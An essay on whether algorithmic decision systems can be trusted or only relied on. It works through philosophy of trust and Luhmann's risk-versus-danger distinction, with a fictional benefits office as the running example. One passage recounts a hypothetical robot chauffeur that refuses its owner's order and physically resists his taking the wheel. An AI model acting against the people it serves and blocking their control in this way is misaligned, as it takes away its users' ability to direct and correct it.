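# Trusting algorithmic decision systems, and who bears the risk of delegating to them

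## What it means to hand a decision to an algorithm and trust the result

An algorithmic decision system is software whose output determines or strongly influences a decision about a person. Benefits agencies, banks and employers all use such systems. Doctors in the United States consult NarxCare, a set of algorithms that score a patient's risk of misusing opioid painkillers. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, point out that this score can affect whether a doctor believes the patient. People who use these systems are delegating, which means they hand over a task or decision while keeping an interest in how it turns out. Philosophers and sociologists developed most of the theory of trust with people in mind, and they still dispute whether it applies to software.

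### From a fixed rule to an agent

The simplest system applies a fixed rule. If a programme is open only to adults, the software compares an applicant's date of birth with today's date to determine whether they are old enough. Other rules encode somebody's judgement, such as a caseworker's hunch that an application needs a second look if the declared rent exceeds the declared income.

A learned score comes from a rule that is fitted to past cases by a training program rather than written by a person. The system then gives each new case a number, such as the estimated probability that a claim contains an error. Nevada's software for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, gives potential errors a risk score so that caseworkers can open the most likely mistakes first (Blake, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, Newsweek, late 2026). Michigan checks each case with both AI and rule-based indicators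 before approval. In three months its system carried out 17,500 reviews and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than nine dollars a review. The state has not disclosed how often the software flags a case wrongly.

A scoring system returns one number, whereas a language-model agent reads free text and documents and carries out several steps in a row. Software called an "agent" is already used in routine administration. Worcestershire County Council in England uses an AI agent to check bus pass applications for wrong photographs, dates of birth and proofs of address. According to Lepone (2026), in *AI helps Worcestershire CC process 2,500 bus pass applications*, the agent processed almost 2,500 applications and nearly 7,500 documents in its first eight months, with human oversight before the final decision. The Kansas labour department has delegated more. PYMNTS's *State Governments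 Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) describes machines there taking on auto-adjudication, while staff concentrate on cases that need human judgement.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* separates full from partial automation so that federal departments can tell which of these arrangements fall under the country's rules. In full automation, the system makes the decision on its own. Partial automation covers everything from an intermediate decision to a score, summary or recommendation that an officer sees, and the rules apply even if the officer has the last word. That seems the right place to draw the line, because a warning on a file probably changes how an eligibility specialist reads it, even though Michigan officials stress that the specialist remains responsible for every decision. Canada's rules exclude software that only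 calculates, or that applies a criterion straight from legislation, such as a minimum age of 18. The wider definition at the start includes such software, since a correct rule still gives a wrong answer when somebody enters the wrong date of birth.

### Who is involved

The developer builds the system, and the deployer is the organisation or person that chooses to use it. The operator, such as a caseworker or doctor, works with its output. The affected person is the one the decision is about, and usually had no say in choosing the system.

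The EU's AI Act uses some of the same words differently. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the Act's 68 definitions, "provider" roughly means the developer, and "deployer" has nearly its ordinary meaning but excludes personal, non-professional use. The Act uses "operator" as a collective name for providers, deployers, importers and other such parties, not for the person at the desk using the system, as the research does. The phrase "affected persons" appears in the definition of AI literacy but is not itself defined.

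One person can fill several of these roles. Someone who lets a shopping agent spend their own money is deployer, operator and affected person at once. In public benefits, different people nearly always fill these roles. By Blake's account, Michigan's earlier system for detecting unemployment fraud, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years, and those people had not chosen the software.

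### A fictional benefits office

In this invented example, an office decides 10,000 benefit claims a year. Caseworkers currently decide every claim, at a cost of 40 euros per claim. They wrongly refuse 300 people who qualify and wrongly pay 300 who do not. A software company offers an algorithm that decides claims for 5 euros each. If nobody rechecks its decisions, the algorithm refuses 2,000 claims, 350 of them wrongly, and wrongly pays 50. Each wrong refusal or payment involves 3,000 euros. The company is the developer, the office is the deployer, the caseworkers who handle the algorithm's output are the operators, and the claimants are the affected persons.

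| Outcome for the same 10,000 claims | Caseworkers | Algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rightly paid | 8,000 | 7,950 |
| Rightly refused | 1,400 | 1,650 |
| Wrongly refused | 300 | 350 |
| Wrongly paid | 300 | 50 |
| Cost of deciding one claim | 40 euros | 5 euros |

The algorithm makes 400 errors, compared with the caseworkers' 600, but it is slightly worse for the 8,300 people who qualify because it wrongly denies 50 more of them. An auditor who checked only for money paid out in error would see those cases fall from 300 to 50 and miss the increase in wrongful denials.

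The payment error rate for SNAP, the American food assistance program, covers overpayments and underpayments, but agencies measure wrongful denials separately. The national rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025. Under a new federal law, most states with a rate of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay part of the cost of benefits. A state could therefore lower its error rate while an eligible family goes without grocery money, as the finance commentator Michael Ryan told Newsweek.

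### Reliance, and what trust adds to it

According to the philosopher Richard Holton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a person who relies on an event plans around the supposition that it will occur, and may still doubt that it will. If the office cuts its staff budget because the algorithm will decide next year's claims, it relies on the algorithm in this sense. People also rely on chairs and on the weather. Many philosophers would not call that trust, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* notes, even though a collapsing chair can hurt someone.

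In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the moral philosopher Annette Baier argued that trust differs from reliance because it depends on another's goodwill. After somebody poisons some of the food at a local shop, shoppers may have to keep buying there. They can rely on new security guards to deter poisoners without trusting anyone's intentions, but they trust the shopkeeper when they count on him to want his customers unharmed. As a first approximation, Baier defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", and she included a lack of goodwill as well. On this definition, the truster must leave the other party able to do harm while feeling confident that they will not do it.

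The word "accepted" misled some readers. Baier (1997), in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, explained that she had not meant a voluntary act, like accepting a marriage proposal, and that a person can trust without ever thinking about the possibility of betrayal. This matters for benefits, since most claimants have presumably never thought about how the office reaches its decisions, yet some may still trust it.

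Baier also distinguished trust from reliance by whether a failure lets people down or betrays them, rather than only disappointing them. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have wronged them. Baier analysed trust as entrusting, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C and gives B some discretion in looking after it. That discretion has limits, so a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well.

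Most philosophers accept that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", in Katherine Hawley's phrase, but disagree about what the factor is. For Russell Hardin, it is the trusted party's self-interest in continuing the relationship, which leads them to take the truster's interests into their own. For Holton, it is the truster's stance of treating the other as a responsible person and being ready to feel betrayed. Hawley argues that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and will do it, whatever their motive.

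Every proposed account of what trust adds to reliance has met counterexamples. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim, so relying on goodwill is not enough for trust. Hawley challenges Holton's account by imagining a partner who relies on her to cook dinner every night and treats her as a responsible person throughout, although both know that she has never let dinner become a matter of trust. Andrew Kirton challenges Hawley's own account with the case of a navy veteran whose ship had sunk. The veteran trusted the rescuers to ignore their commitment to save officers first, and felt betrayed when they honoured it. The dispute matters for algorithms because what trust adds to reliance largely determines whether software can be trusted at all or only relied on.

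Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the trusted party, roughly the competence and willingness that make the trust well placed. Either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi recall Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification and whose patients very likely trusted her. Prejudice about someone's gender or race can also lead people to disbelieve a person who deserves belief.

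On Hawley's account, to distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment and to be unwilling to rely on it. Distrust is therefore more than the absence of trust, since a patient neither trusts nor distrusts her doctor to repair her car. It is also more than a decision not to rely on someone, since people may leave a colleague alone because she is busy. A claimant who keeps copies of everything because she expects the office to lose her papers comes close to distrust in this sense, though she still has to depend on the office.

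### Three accounts of trust and risk

Nickel and Vaesen (2012), in *Risk and Trust*, start with a deliberately minimal definition of trust as a disposition to rely willingly on a person or entity to do things that benefit or protect one's interests in some domain. "Willingly" excludes reliance that comes only from coercion or a lack of alternatives. If a claimant has only one office to apply to, applying there doesn't show that she trusts the office, let alone its software. To trust the office, she would need some independent reason, such as its record.

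The main example is a client deciding whether to hire a firm called WDC to dredge a harbour. The dredging may expose wildlife to contaminants, and engineers' estimates of that harm are very uncertain. The client can study the risks of the job herself, or she can judge whether WDC is trustworthy by considering its reputation, the regulators above it and its wish to keep its good name. Both are ways to decide whether to rely on WDC, and she can often use one when the other isn't possible.

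Now suppose the client also takes out insurance, so her welfare depends less on WDC doing the work properly. She investigates the firm's whole history and its methods, so she depends less on its word. She draws up a plan to monitor each stage. WDC still dredges the same harbour, but each step reduces her need to trust it. Nickel and Vaesen conclude that the reasons for trusting differ in kind from the reasons a risk assessment produces, and that the two to some extent exclude each other.

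A benefits office that uses an algorithm to decide claims can test it on old claims whose right answers it knows, have caseworkers recheck refusals, and write compensation into the contract. A claimant can do almost none of this, so she has to rely on trust more than the office does, with less evidence to base it on.

In a high-stakes example from Nickel and Vaesen, Q organises a protest group under a repressive government and faces prison if anyone talks. She cannot run the group alone, so she badly needs people she can trust, but she also needs much better grounds for trusting them than somebody with little to lose would need. A theory of trust should explain both this case and the dredging case, and theorists have tried to do so in three ways.

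One family of theories, which goes back to Hobbes, treats trust as a bet on what other people will do. In the simplest version, *p* is the probability that the other party performs, *G* is the gain if they do, and *L* is the loss if they do not. Relying on them is better than abstaining when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*. If the loss is nine times the gain, *p* has to exceed 0.9, which is why Q must be so careful. The dredging case counts against this view, which implies that the client who has researched, insured and monitored everything has perfect grounds for trust, when intuitively she no longer needs much of it.

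Other theorists see trust as an alternative to calculation. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann saw it mainly as a way of reducing complexity, in which people rely on others instead of assessing each risk themselves. Guido Möllering goes further and describes trust as involving a leap of faith, as when patients suspend the weighing of pros and cons before surgery. This view explains why checking displaces trust, but it explains Q less well. Pamela Hieronymi argues that trusting a person means having already answered the question of whether they are trustworthy, and it is hard to see how anyone could answer that while setting aside severe risks they know about.

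On the remaining view, which developed from Baier's work, trust is a moral expectation. A person who fails to meet it is open to blame, whereas a failed prediction is only disappointing. If the expectation is sound, it removes much of the risk the other person poses and lets both sides attend to other dangers. Checking comes before trust, and continued surveillance suggests that trust has failed or never formed. Nickel and Vaesen find that this view only partly fits their two cases. Moral responsibility is a weak guarantee among strangers under pressure, though close associates may become more dependable when things get hard.

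Suppose the manager of the benefits office tests the algorithm on a thousand old claims, likes the result and signs the contract. A theorist who sees trust as a bet would say that she trusts the algorithm because the odds are good. Möllering would say that she tested it instead of trusting it. On the moral view, whom or what she trusted depends on whom she would blame if a batch of refusals turned out to be wrong. If she would blame the software company, any trust she had was in the company. The bet account is probably the most useful of the three to the manager, who has figures to work with, but it offers little to a claimant who has never seen them.

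### The questions in order

Anyone who has to approve the office's plan, or judge it afterwards, has several questions to answer before considering error rates. It is hard to tell how serious "400 errors" is without knowing whom the errors affect and who chose to take the risk.

1. Who takes the risk of the delegation, and who is only exposed to it?
2. Can anyone trust the algorithm itself, or only rely on it?
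3. Do the engineers, the company and the office deserve trust?
4. How often does the system fail, in which direction, and is the saving worth it?
5. Do the caseworkers lean on its output too much, or too little?
6. Who answers for a wrong refusal?
7. Who pays for it?
8. What can a claimant do to contest the decision, refuse the system or act on her distrust of it?

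## Working out who takes the risk and who is exposed to it

When the manager of a benefits office signs the contract for an algorithm, she knows what she is choosing and could have kept her caseworkers instead. A claimant hears of the change, if at all, when a letter arrives. Luhmann, the sociologist who saw trust as a way of reducing complexity, developed terms for this difference. The difference depends on who made the decision, not on how likely the harm is.

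### Why anyone needs trust

Luhmann's *Trust and Power* begins with a person who has no trust at all. She could not even get up in the morning, because anything might happen and she could not tell which fears deserved attention. Precautions would not help her, since each one requires trusting something else, such as the bolt on a door.

Luhmann used "complexity" to mean that the world contains more possibilities than any person or organisation can respond to. Other people add to it because each sees the world from a different position and can act on what they see. The future also adds to it because it holds far more possibilities than can ever come about. In their introduction to the 2017 edition of *Trust and Power*, Christian Morgner and Michael King highlight Luhmann's idea that trust lets people "prune the future" until they can act in the present.

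In *Trust as a Social Reality*, Lewis and Weigert (1985) restate the idea in terms of probability. A person who trusts treats most possible futures as if they had zero probability. Prediction also narrows the range of futures, but it requires information about causes, and nobody has the time or means to predict everything that bears on a decision. A claimant trusts, in Luhmann's early, broad sense, when she posts her payslips to the benefits office even though somebody could lose them or the software could misread a figure.

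### Familiarity, confidence and trust

Twenty years later, Luhmann divided up this broad sense. *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann 2000, first published in 1988) starts with familiarity. People sort the world into the known and the unknown, and handle the unknown in terms of the known. A claimant knows the form, the waiting room and the letterhead. These can all stay the same when the office replaces her caseworker with software, even though the way it decides has changed. Luhmann did not count familiarity as trust, but he thought that trust could grow only in a familiar world and that a single event could destroy it. His example is the discovery that scientists have faked data to publish something spectacular.

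Confidence is the normal attitude to things that might go wrong. People expect politicians to try to avoid war, and they expect not to be hit by a car that leaves the road during their Sunday walk. They mostly ignore the possibility of disappointment, partly because disappointment is rare and partly because they would not know what else to do. Someone who leaves the house every morning without considering whether to carry a weapon has confidence in this sense.

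Trust begins with a choice the person could have made differently. A buyer can turn down a used car that may prove defective. Parents can hire a babysitter and leave him unsupervised in the flat, or they can stay at home. They can avoid the possible damage only by giving up the advantage. Luhmann added that trust is needed only when the damage could exceed the advantage. Otherwise the parents would simply calculate that the evening out was worth it.

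Confidence and trust differ in how people see their own part in a disappointment. A pedestrian who gets hit on the pavement blames the driver. Someone who buys a defective car may be furious with the dealer, but he also has to consider that he chose the car, and he may regret it. One attitude can turn into the other.

Confidence turns into trust when people gain an alternative. Elections do this to some extent for confidence in politicians, because voters can choose whom to rely on, "at least if your party wins", as Luhmann put it. If voters come to believe that their ballots have no influence, their trust becomes confidence again. Everyone who takes part in an economy needs confidence in money because they have to accept it, but people who save it or choose one investment over another also need trust.

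Suppose the benefits office added a box to its form that let claimants ask for a human decision. A claimant who left it empty would have chosen the algorithm, and might regret that if it wrongly refused her. If the queue for a human decision then grew to eight months, few people with rent to pay could wait, and most would again have no real choice but the algorithm. The box might do more to shift blame onto claimants than to protect them. Luhmann thought that political and economic liberalism tries to turn confidence into trust in this way, by insisting on free choice, and neglects how much confidence people still need just to take part.

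### Risk and danger

Luhmann called possible damage a risk if it could follow from a person's own decision, and a danger if it came from outside. The distinction doesn't depend on how likely the damage is, so even a nearly certain loss is a danger to someone who had no say.

In *Risk*, first published in German in 1991, Luhmann (2017) traced the word to the end of the Middle Ages. Some early uses are in contracts that settled who would bear a loss. European languages already had words for danger, luck and venture, so he supposed that people needed a new word for a problem the old ones did not quite express.

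A danger can turn into a risk once people have a way to avoid it. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) repeat Luhmann's well-known example: rain was a danger before umbrellas existed, but once umbrellas are easy to get, anyone who goes out without one takes the risk of getting wet. New technology creates risks even for people who want nothing to do with it. Expectant parents who ignore an available prenatal test, for example, have in practice decided to go without the result.

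Declining a risk also leaves people exposed to harm. Esposito (2024) gives the example of vaccination in *The Dilemma of Trust in the Risk Society*. A vaccine may have side effects, but going without it leaves a higher chance of serious illness. Similarly, if the office manager keeps the caseworkers, they will go on making their own mistakes, and she could come to regret that too.

When someone takes a risk, their decision often puts other people in danger. Paaßen and colleagues point out that a government running a nuclear power plant takes a risk, while ordinary people in a neighbouring country face a danger. If an accident happens, the two sides are likely to disagree about who caused it. In *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, Iguchi draws on Luhmann to analyse the dispute over the cause of that disaster and the responsibility for it as an "attribution conflict".

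### Whom it makes sense to ask for trust

Paaßen and colleagues apply the distinction between risk and danger to artificial intelligence. In their analysis, a practitioner who uses an AI system takes a risk, while the future that the decisions bring about is a danger to the people affected. The risk-takers include anyone who decides whether to buy or regulate a system, how to set it up, or whether to follow its recommendation, so a caseworker who may overrule the algorithm takes some of the risk. For claimants, the algorithm is one more part of a system they could already hardly avoid. Since Luhmann links trust to risk and confidence to danger, Paaßen and colleagues conclude that expecting people in this position to trust AI is "meaningless".

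On this theory, only someone with an alternative can trust a system. This does not mean that claimants without one must be hostile, or that the system must be bad. But an office that tells them "you can trust our new system" is asking for an attitude they cannot take. It could more sensibly try to earn their confidence. Affected people can still criticise the institutions that use the AI. Paaßen and colleagues also defend justified distrust of such uses, which seems to require no alternative, since a person can sense that something is wrong with a practice she cannot leave.

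By contrast, someone who subscribes to a personal AI agent and lets it book her travel could have booked the trip herself, and she accepts that the agent may buy a ticket she cannot return. If it books the wrong date, she may be angry with the developer, but she will probably also think that she should have checked. This is trust in Luhmann's sense, even if what she trusts turns out to be the company. A claimant whom the office's algorithm wrongly refuses will not blame herself in this way, because her only alternative was not to apply. This difference can exist even if the two systems are equally accurate. The subscriber takes the risk only for herself, though. If the agent mixes up the dates of a trip with a friend, the friend has faced a danger instead of a risk.

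### The ledger

In the invented benefits office, the gains and losses fall on different people. The table gives yearly sums in euros for 10,000 claims, assuming that each wrong decision puts 3,000 euros at stake and that nobody corrects it.

| | Caseworkers | Algorithm | Change for the office | Change for claimants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of deciding the claims | 400,000 | 50,000 | +350,000 | 0 |
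| Paid to people who do not qualify | 900,000 | 150,000 | +750,000 | −750,000 |
| Withheld from people who qualify | 900,000 | 1,050,000 | +150,000 | −150,000 |
| Total change | | | +1,250,000 | −900,000 |

The office gains 1.25 million euros a year, and total errors fall from 600 to 400. Of that gain, 350,000 euros comes from cheaper work, and the other 900,000 is money that claimants no longer receive. Most of that money used to go to people who did not qualify, and the office is right to save it. But 150,000 euros should have gone to people who did qualify, and the office's accounts show this amount as a saving like the rest.

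So the office profits from one kind of error, the wrongful refusal. In Luhmann's terms, these refusals are part of the office's risk because they can follow from its decision to buy the algorithm. His distinction identifies who made that decision but not who bears the loss. Unless appeals, courts or a scandal shift the loss back to the office, people who had no part in the decision bear all of it.

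The totals, which differ by 50 wrongful refusals, also do not show how many people the change harms, because the algorithm may wrongly refuse different people than the caseworkers would have. If its 350 wrongful refusals include all 300 people the caseworkers would have wrongly refused, the change harms 50 people. If the two groups do not overlap at all, it harms 350 people and benefits 300 others.

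The extra loss averages about 18 euros for each of the 8,300 people who qualify, which the manager may think small beside a gain of 1.25 million. But most of those people lose nothing, while 350 lose 3,000 euros each, which might be several months' rent. Luhmann's work suggests why claimants might not share the manager's view. He observed that people won't accept a calculation of expected gains and losses if a possible misfortune would be a disaster for them, however unlikely it is. Subsistence farmers, for example, avoid risks because one failure could leave them without seed. Luhmann called the point at which a loss becomes a disaster the disaster threshold. He thought it was probably very different for people who make a decision and people who live with it, so there is little hope that they will agree on the calculation.

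People also put up with much less damage from other people's decisions than from their own, a double standard that Esposito describes, drawing on Luhmann's later work. Her example is reckless driving, which a driver and a passenger see very differently. An office that defends its algorithm by pointing to a fall in total errors should therefore expect some claimants to be unimpressed, even those who take bigger risks with their own money.

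### How much choice is enough

Luhmann conceded that the line between confidence and trust is to a large extent "a matter of definition". A sick person, for example, can see a doctor or suffer alone. One observer may describe the visit as a risky choice, and so as trust, while another may describe it as unavoidable confidence in medicine.

"Meaningless" therefore seems too strong. The office could say that it forces nobody to apply for benefits, so every claimant has chosen to deal with it. A claimant could answer that she needs the benefits to pay her rent. One might side with the claimant, but Luhmann's theory does not settle the dispute. It only shows that they disagree about whether she had a real alternative.

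Paaßen and colleagues offer a firmer test, because in their reading taking a risk requires both knowledge and control. A sixteenth-century sailor who knows about pirates and crosses the Atlantic anyway takes the risk of capture. A sailor who has never heard of pirates cannot take that risk, and a slave forced to sail faces a danger however much he knows. The claimant usually has neither knowledge nor control, since she does not know how the office decides and has no other office to go to.

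It is harder to say whether voters, patients and customers take the risk or are only exposed to it. A voter knows there is a choice, but one ballot rarely decides anything, and few elections are decided by the software in a benefits office. A patient may choose her doctor carefully but have no say in the software the doctor consults, such as NarxCare, which scores patients for opioid misuse. A customer who dislikes one insurer's scoring system can try another insurer, unless the others use the same system. Luhmann thought that people cannot leave the largest systems, such as the economy and politics, and that someone who lacks confidence in them "can only feel unhappy and complain about it".

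Choice is a matter of degree, and a person can have a choice about one harm but not another. The patient takes a risk with her doctor but faces a danger from the score. So it is probably better to classify each possible harm as a risk or a danger than to classify the person. The test is whether she knew about the harm and could have avoided it without giving up too much. By that test, even the subscriber to the travel agent faces some dangers. If she has no idea that a fraudulent seller could deceive the agent, she did not choose that danger when she chose the agent.

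### Whether trust needs a conscious choice

In *The Consequences of Modernity*, the British sociologist Anthony Giddens (1990) kept Luhmann's distinctions but rejected the link between trust and deliberate choice. He argued that trust is usually a continuous state. For example, he goes upstairs in his house without fear and without weighing alternatives, although he knows very little about how the architect and the builder made it safe. He defined trust as confidence in the reliability of a person or system, where that confidence expresses faith in someone's honour or love, or in the correctness of technical knowledge. On this definition, a claimant can trust the office's way of deciding without ever having thought about it, much as Baier allowed that people can trust without considering betrayal.

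Giddens also objected to Luhmann's remark that a person who refrains from action runs no risk. He replied that inaction is often risky and that some risks, such as nuclear war, threaten people whether they like it or not. The two disagree less on this point than the exchange suggests. Luhmann's essay ends by describing risk as future damage that people will have to see as a consequence of their own "action or omission", and Esposito notes that three years later Luhmann denied that avoiding a risk leads to safety.

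The objection about deliberate choice is harder to answer, because people ordinarily say they trust banks and bridges they never chose. But a broader definition of trust doesn't change the inequality between the office and the claimant, since only the manager could have decided otherwise. It defeats only the claim that asking the claimant for trust makes no sense, though this may still be asking a lot of her.

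Frederiksen (2014), in *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, studied how trusting feels to the people who do it. He interviewed 19 people in Denmark in 2009 and 2010, eleven men and eight women aged 23 to 72, for 90 to 120 minutes each. He found them through a school, a social services department, a homeless shelter and his wider acquaintance. He asked them to compare their trust in friends, relatives, colleagues and strangers. He avoided asking why they trusted somebody, because people then produce reasons so as not to seem gullible.

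His interviewees rarely described trusting as a decision to take a chance. They kept trust and risk apart, often by keeping certain matters out of a relationship in advance. Carl did not want to mix friendship and money, so he never had to wonder whether a friend would repay him. Leon lent his brother 60,000 euros and told him he need not repay it until he was back on his feet, which in effect made the loan a gift. If the money never came back, Leon would not have to think of it as a bad decision. Yvonne had run out of petrol and accepted a lift from a helpful stranger without hesitating. She began to consider what might happen only once she was in the car, and she asked him to pull over.

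Frederiksen concluded that trust and risk are alternative ways of dealing with uncertainty, and that people who have started to weigh somebody's trustworthiness have already stopped trusting. This contradicts Luhmann's view that people choose to trust knowing they may regret it, but it fits rather well with his idea of risk as a state of mind in which people try to anticipate what others will later blame on their decisions. People did make a conscious decision in some very close relationships. Carol knew that one of her brothers did not repay loans and another broke agreements, and she had decided to put up with it.

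Frederiksen's sample is small, and he did not aim to make it representative. He also studied only trust between people, and suspected that trusting an institution feels markedly different. His findings therefore count against Luhmann's babysitter example more than against anything Luhmann wrote about money or politics. If they carry over to offices, a leaflet that invites claimants to study the algorithm's error rates could end the trust that the office hoped to build.

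### What trust gains over distrust

Distrust simplifies decisions too. Lewis and Weigert describe it as a course of suspicion, monitoring and safeguards, which at least tells people what to do next. Esposito explains why Luhmann nevertheless thought that trust achieves more. People who trust know enough to leave the details alone, which she calls "controlled indifference", so they can act on many more possibilities than they could examine themselves. They monitor their trust instead of checking each fact, and can withdraw it after a disappointment. People who distrust accept less information and depend more on what they do accept.

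A manager who trusts the software company can spend her time on other things. If she distrusts it, she can have caseworkers recheck all 2,000 refusals and rely on their judgement instead. That costs 80,000 euros a year if a recheck costs as much as a fresh decision. Given the ledger, the expense may be worthwhile. Esposito's argument is about how much people can take on when they trust, and a manager can still take on too much.

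Claimants get little of this benefit, since they have nothing to decide. A claimant who posts her payslips and waits is mostly hoping rather than trusting, a distinction Esposito takes from Luhmann. Someone who hopes wishes for a good outcome despite the uncertainty, whereas someone who trusts makes a decision that depends on other people and knows that she may regret it.

Esposito thinks that giving people more information does not reliably increase their trust. It makes them aware of more things that could go wrong and more decisions that somebody could have made differently, so trust can fall even when the decision-makers are competent and open. She cites research in which people distrust doctors but still trust "my doctor". Luhmann had noticed the same about banks and bureaucracies, which people may dislike in general while praising the service they get. A claimant might likewise think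 badly of the benefits office but trust the caseworker she has dealt with for years. Replacing that caseworker with an algorithm would remove the one person there she trusted.

Luhmann expected a loss of trust and a loss of confidence to have different effects. People who lack trust hold back. They put off seeing a doctor or, like the wealthy Brazilians in his example, invest in superfluous apartment buildings instead of industry. People who lack confidence in a system they cannot leave become alienated, which may have no immediate effect on the system. A software company can lose the contract if the manager stops trusting it, but an office may not notice for years that its claimants have lost confidence, because they still need the money and keep applying.

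## Deciding whether the system itself can be trusted or only relied on

A benefits office manager who says she trusts a new algorithm may only mean that she trusts the company that built it. If she means the software itself, several philosophers think she is mistaken, even if the algorithm never gets a claim wrong. They think an algorithm can be reliable, but that the concept of trust doesn't apply to it, just as it doesn't apply to the weather. Other philosophers have tried to describe a kind of trust that a machine could deserve.

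### The argument against trusting machines

The argument is short:

1. Trusting something means relying on it and also expecting goodwill from it, or a commitment, or some responsiveness to the fact that one is counting on it.
2. Algorithms have no goodwill, make no commitments and do not respond to being counted on.
3. So people can rely on algorithms but cannot trust them.

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, describe a similar argument that they consider common but reject. They point out that, if the argument works, calling an algorithm either trustworthy or untrustworthy is a category mistake, like giving a number a colour. The argument therefore doesn't show that algorithms are untrustworthy in the way that a person who wants to hurt us is.

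In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) supports the first premise by comparing a thief with a patient. Stan has watched Jane leave her house at nine and return at seven every Monday for a month, and he relies on her to do it again so that he can burgle the house. Brendan relies on Dr Smith, who has treated his chronic illness for 15 years, to relieve his pain. Only Brendan seems to trust anyone. Jane may well be more predictable than Dr Smith, so predictability can't explain the difference. Hatherley also quotes Hardin, who wrote that he would not "in our usual sense" trust a fully programmed automaton, even one that tried to serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily.

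*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) replies to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which wanted people to be able to trust the technology, the organisations behind it and the wider social system around it. Ryan objects only to trust in the technology. He breaks trust into five parts: the person who trusts is confident that the other party will do something, believes them competent to do it, is vulnerable to them, may feel betrayed if they fail, and expects them to act from a suitable motive. He argues that AI can meet the first three conditions but not the last two, and tests this against three accounts of trust.

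The rational account treats trust as a bet on what the other party will do, whatever their motive. AI can be trusted in this sense, but Ryan thinks the account describes only reliance. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, he argues that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, yet may reasonably differ about whether to trust them. People also make peace treaties with those who have broken their word before, though a prediction based on that record would give them little reason to.

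The affective account, which Ryan takes mainly from the philosopher Karen Jones, requires the trusted party to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. Programmers can give a machine something like motives, but Ryan holds that nothing the machine does matters to it.

The normative account of trust requires the trusted party to understand what others expect, to be free to do otherwise and to be an appropriate target of blame. Ryan imagines a friend whose secret is that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement. Anyone who knows this should call the police, even though the friend may feel betrayed. A locked drawer would keep the secret better, but it could not decide that the secret should be revealed. Ryan thinks that AI, like the drawer, cannot make that kind of decision.

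Ryan's argument is weakest where he dismisses the rational account. Someone who thinks that trust is a bet will say that he has settled the question by definition. Philip Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes gave a better reason to reject that account in 2010, which Durán and Pozzi quote. If trust were only a bet, it would be hard to explain why people rightly feel betrayed by malice and angry at carelessness, since losing a bet gives nobody a grievance. Nickel and his colleagues concluded that any workable idea of trustworthy technology would have to differ greatly from trustworthiness between people.

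### The betrayal test

Baier's contrast between disappointment and betrayal is therefore important, because critics of trust in AI use it to test whether someone trusted or only relied. Ryan's examples of mere disappointment are a computer that will not start, a lift that is out of order and a dog that tears up the couch. Each is annoying, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by it.

By this test, people too can be relied on without being trusted. Ryan takes an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. If they know this, they can rely on him, and he can disappoint them but not betray them. Similarly, if a benefits office corrects wrongful refusals only because a court fines it, claimants might rely on the office without trusting it.

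Herman Tavani, who is more sympathetic to trust in machines, offers a harder case in which he owns a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. His wife needs to get to hospital, so he orders the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and resists when he tries to take the wheel. Tavani feels let down, but he concedes that it would be unfair to say the robot betrayed him, since its programming gave it no choice. Ryan takes this as an admission that the trust was misplaced.

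Some people may feel betrayed by their computers, but the test is whether that feeling fits. We can't know whether a claimant could fittingly feel betrayed by an algorithm without already knowing whether an algorithm can wrong her, which is close to what the test was supposed to establish. Zanotti and colleagues describe a similar stalemate, in which philosophers disagree about both what trust means and which relationships count as trust, so they can't settle the meaning by checking it against agreed cases.

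Still, the test draws attention to the people behind the algorithm who may be to blame. Suppose the office's algorithm misreads a payslip and withholds 3,000 euros from a claimant who qualifies. If she is more than disappointed, she will want to know who let it happen. Perhaps the manager cancelled the rechecks to save money. Hatherley makes the same observation about medicine, where people look to the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital when an AI's misdiagnosis leads to an avoidable death. Even those who think the algorithm can betray someone would presumably want the manager to answer for the error too.

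### Losing someone who could be trusted

Hatherley mainly worries about what happens to patients when AI becomes better than doctors. If an AI system is a tool like a stethoscope, patients still trust the doctor who interprets its output. But if the system outperforms the doctor at diagnosis and at choosing treatments, she has a duty to defer to it. The patient then depends on the machine's judgement, which he can rely on but not trust. Patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and stick to a treatment, so losing that trust could make them less cooperative even as diagnoses improve.

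In *Medical AI*, Mainz raises three objections to Hatherley. The first is that medical AI can be trustworthy on at least one philosophical account of trust. The second is that, even if that account is wrong, people mostly care whether medical AI is reliable. The third is that Hatherley is mistaken to say that trust itself creates obligations for the person trusted.

Mainz seems right about obligations. Hatherley already has to make an exception for misguided trust, such as asking a dermatologist friend to take out one's wisdom teeth. A doctor also owes proper care to a patient who distrusts her, so her duty probably comes from her role. The point about reliability is less convincing outside narrow tasks. Someone who wants a scan read may care only about accuracy. A claimant who can't get payslips because her employer has gone bankrupt needs somebody who will work out what to do, and her caseworker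 may have been that person.

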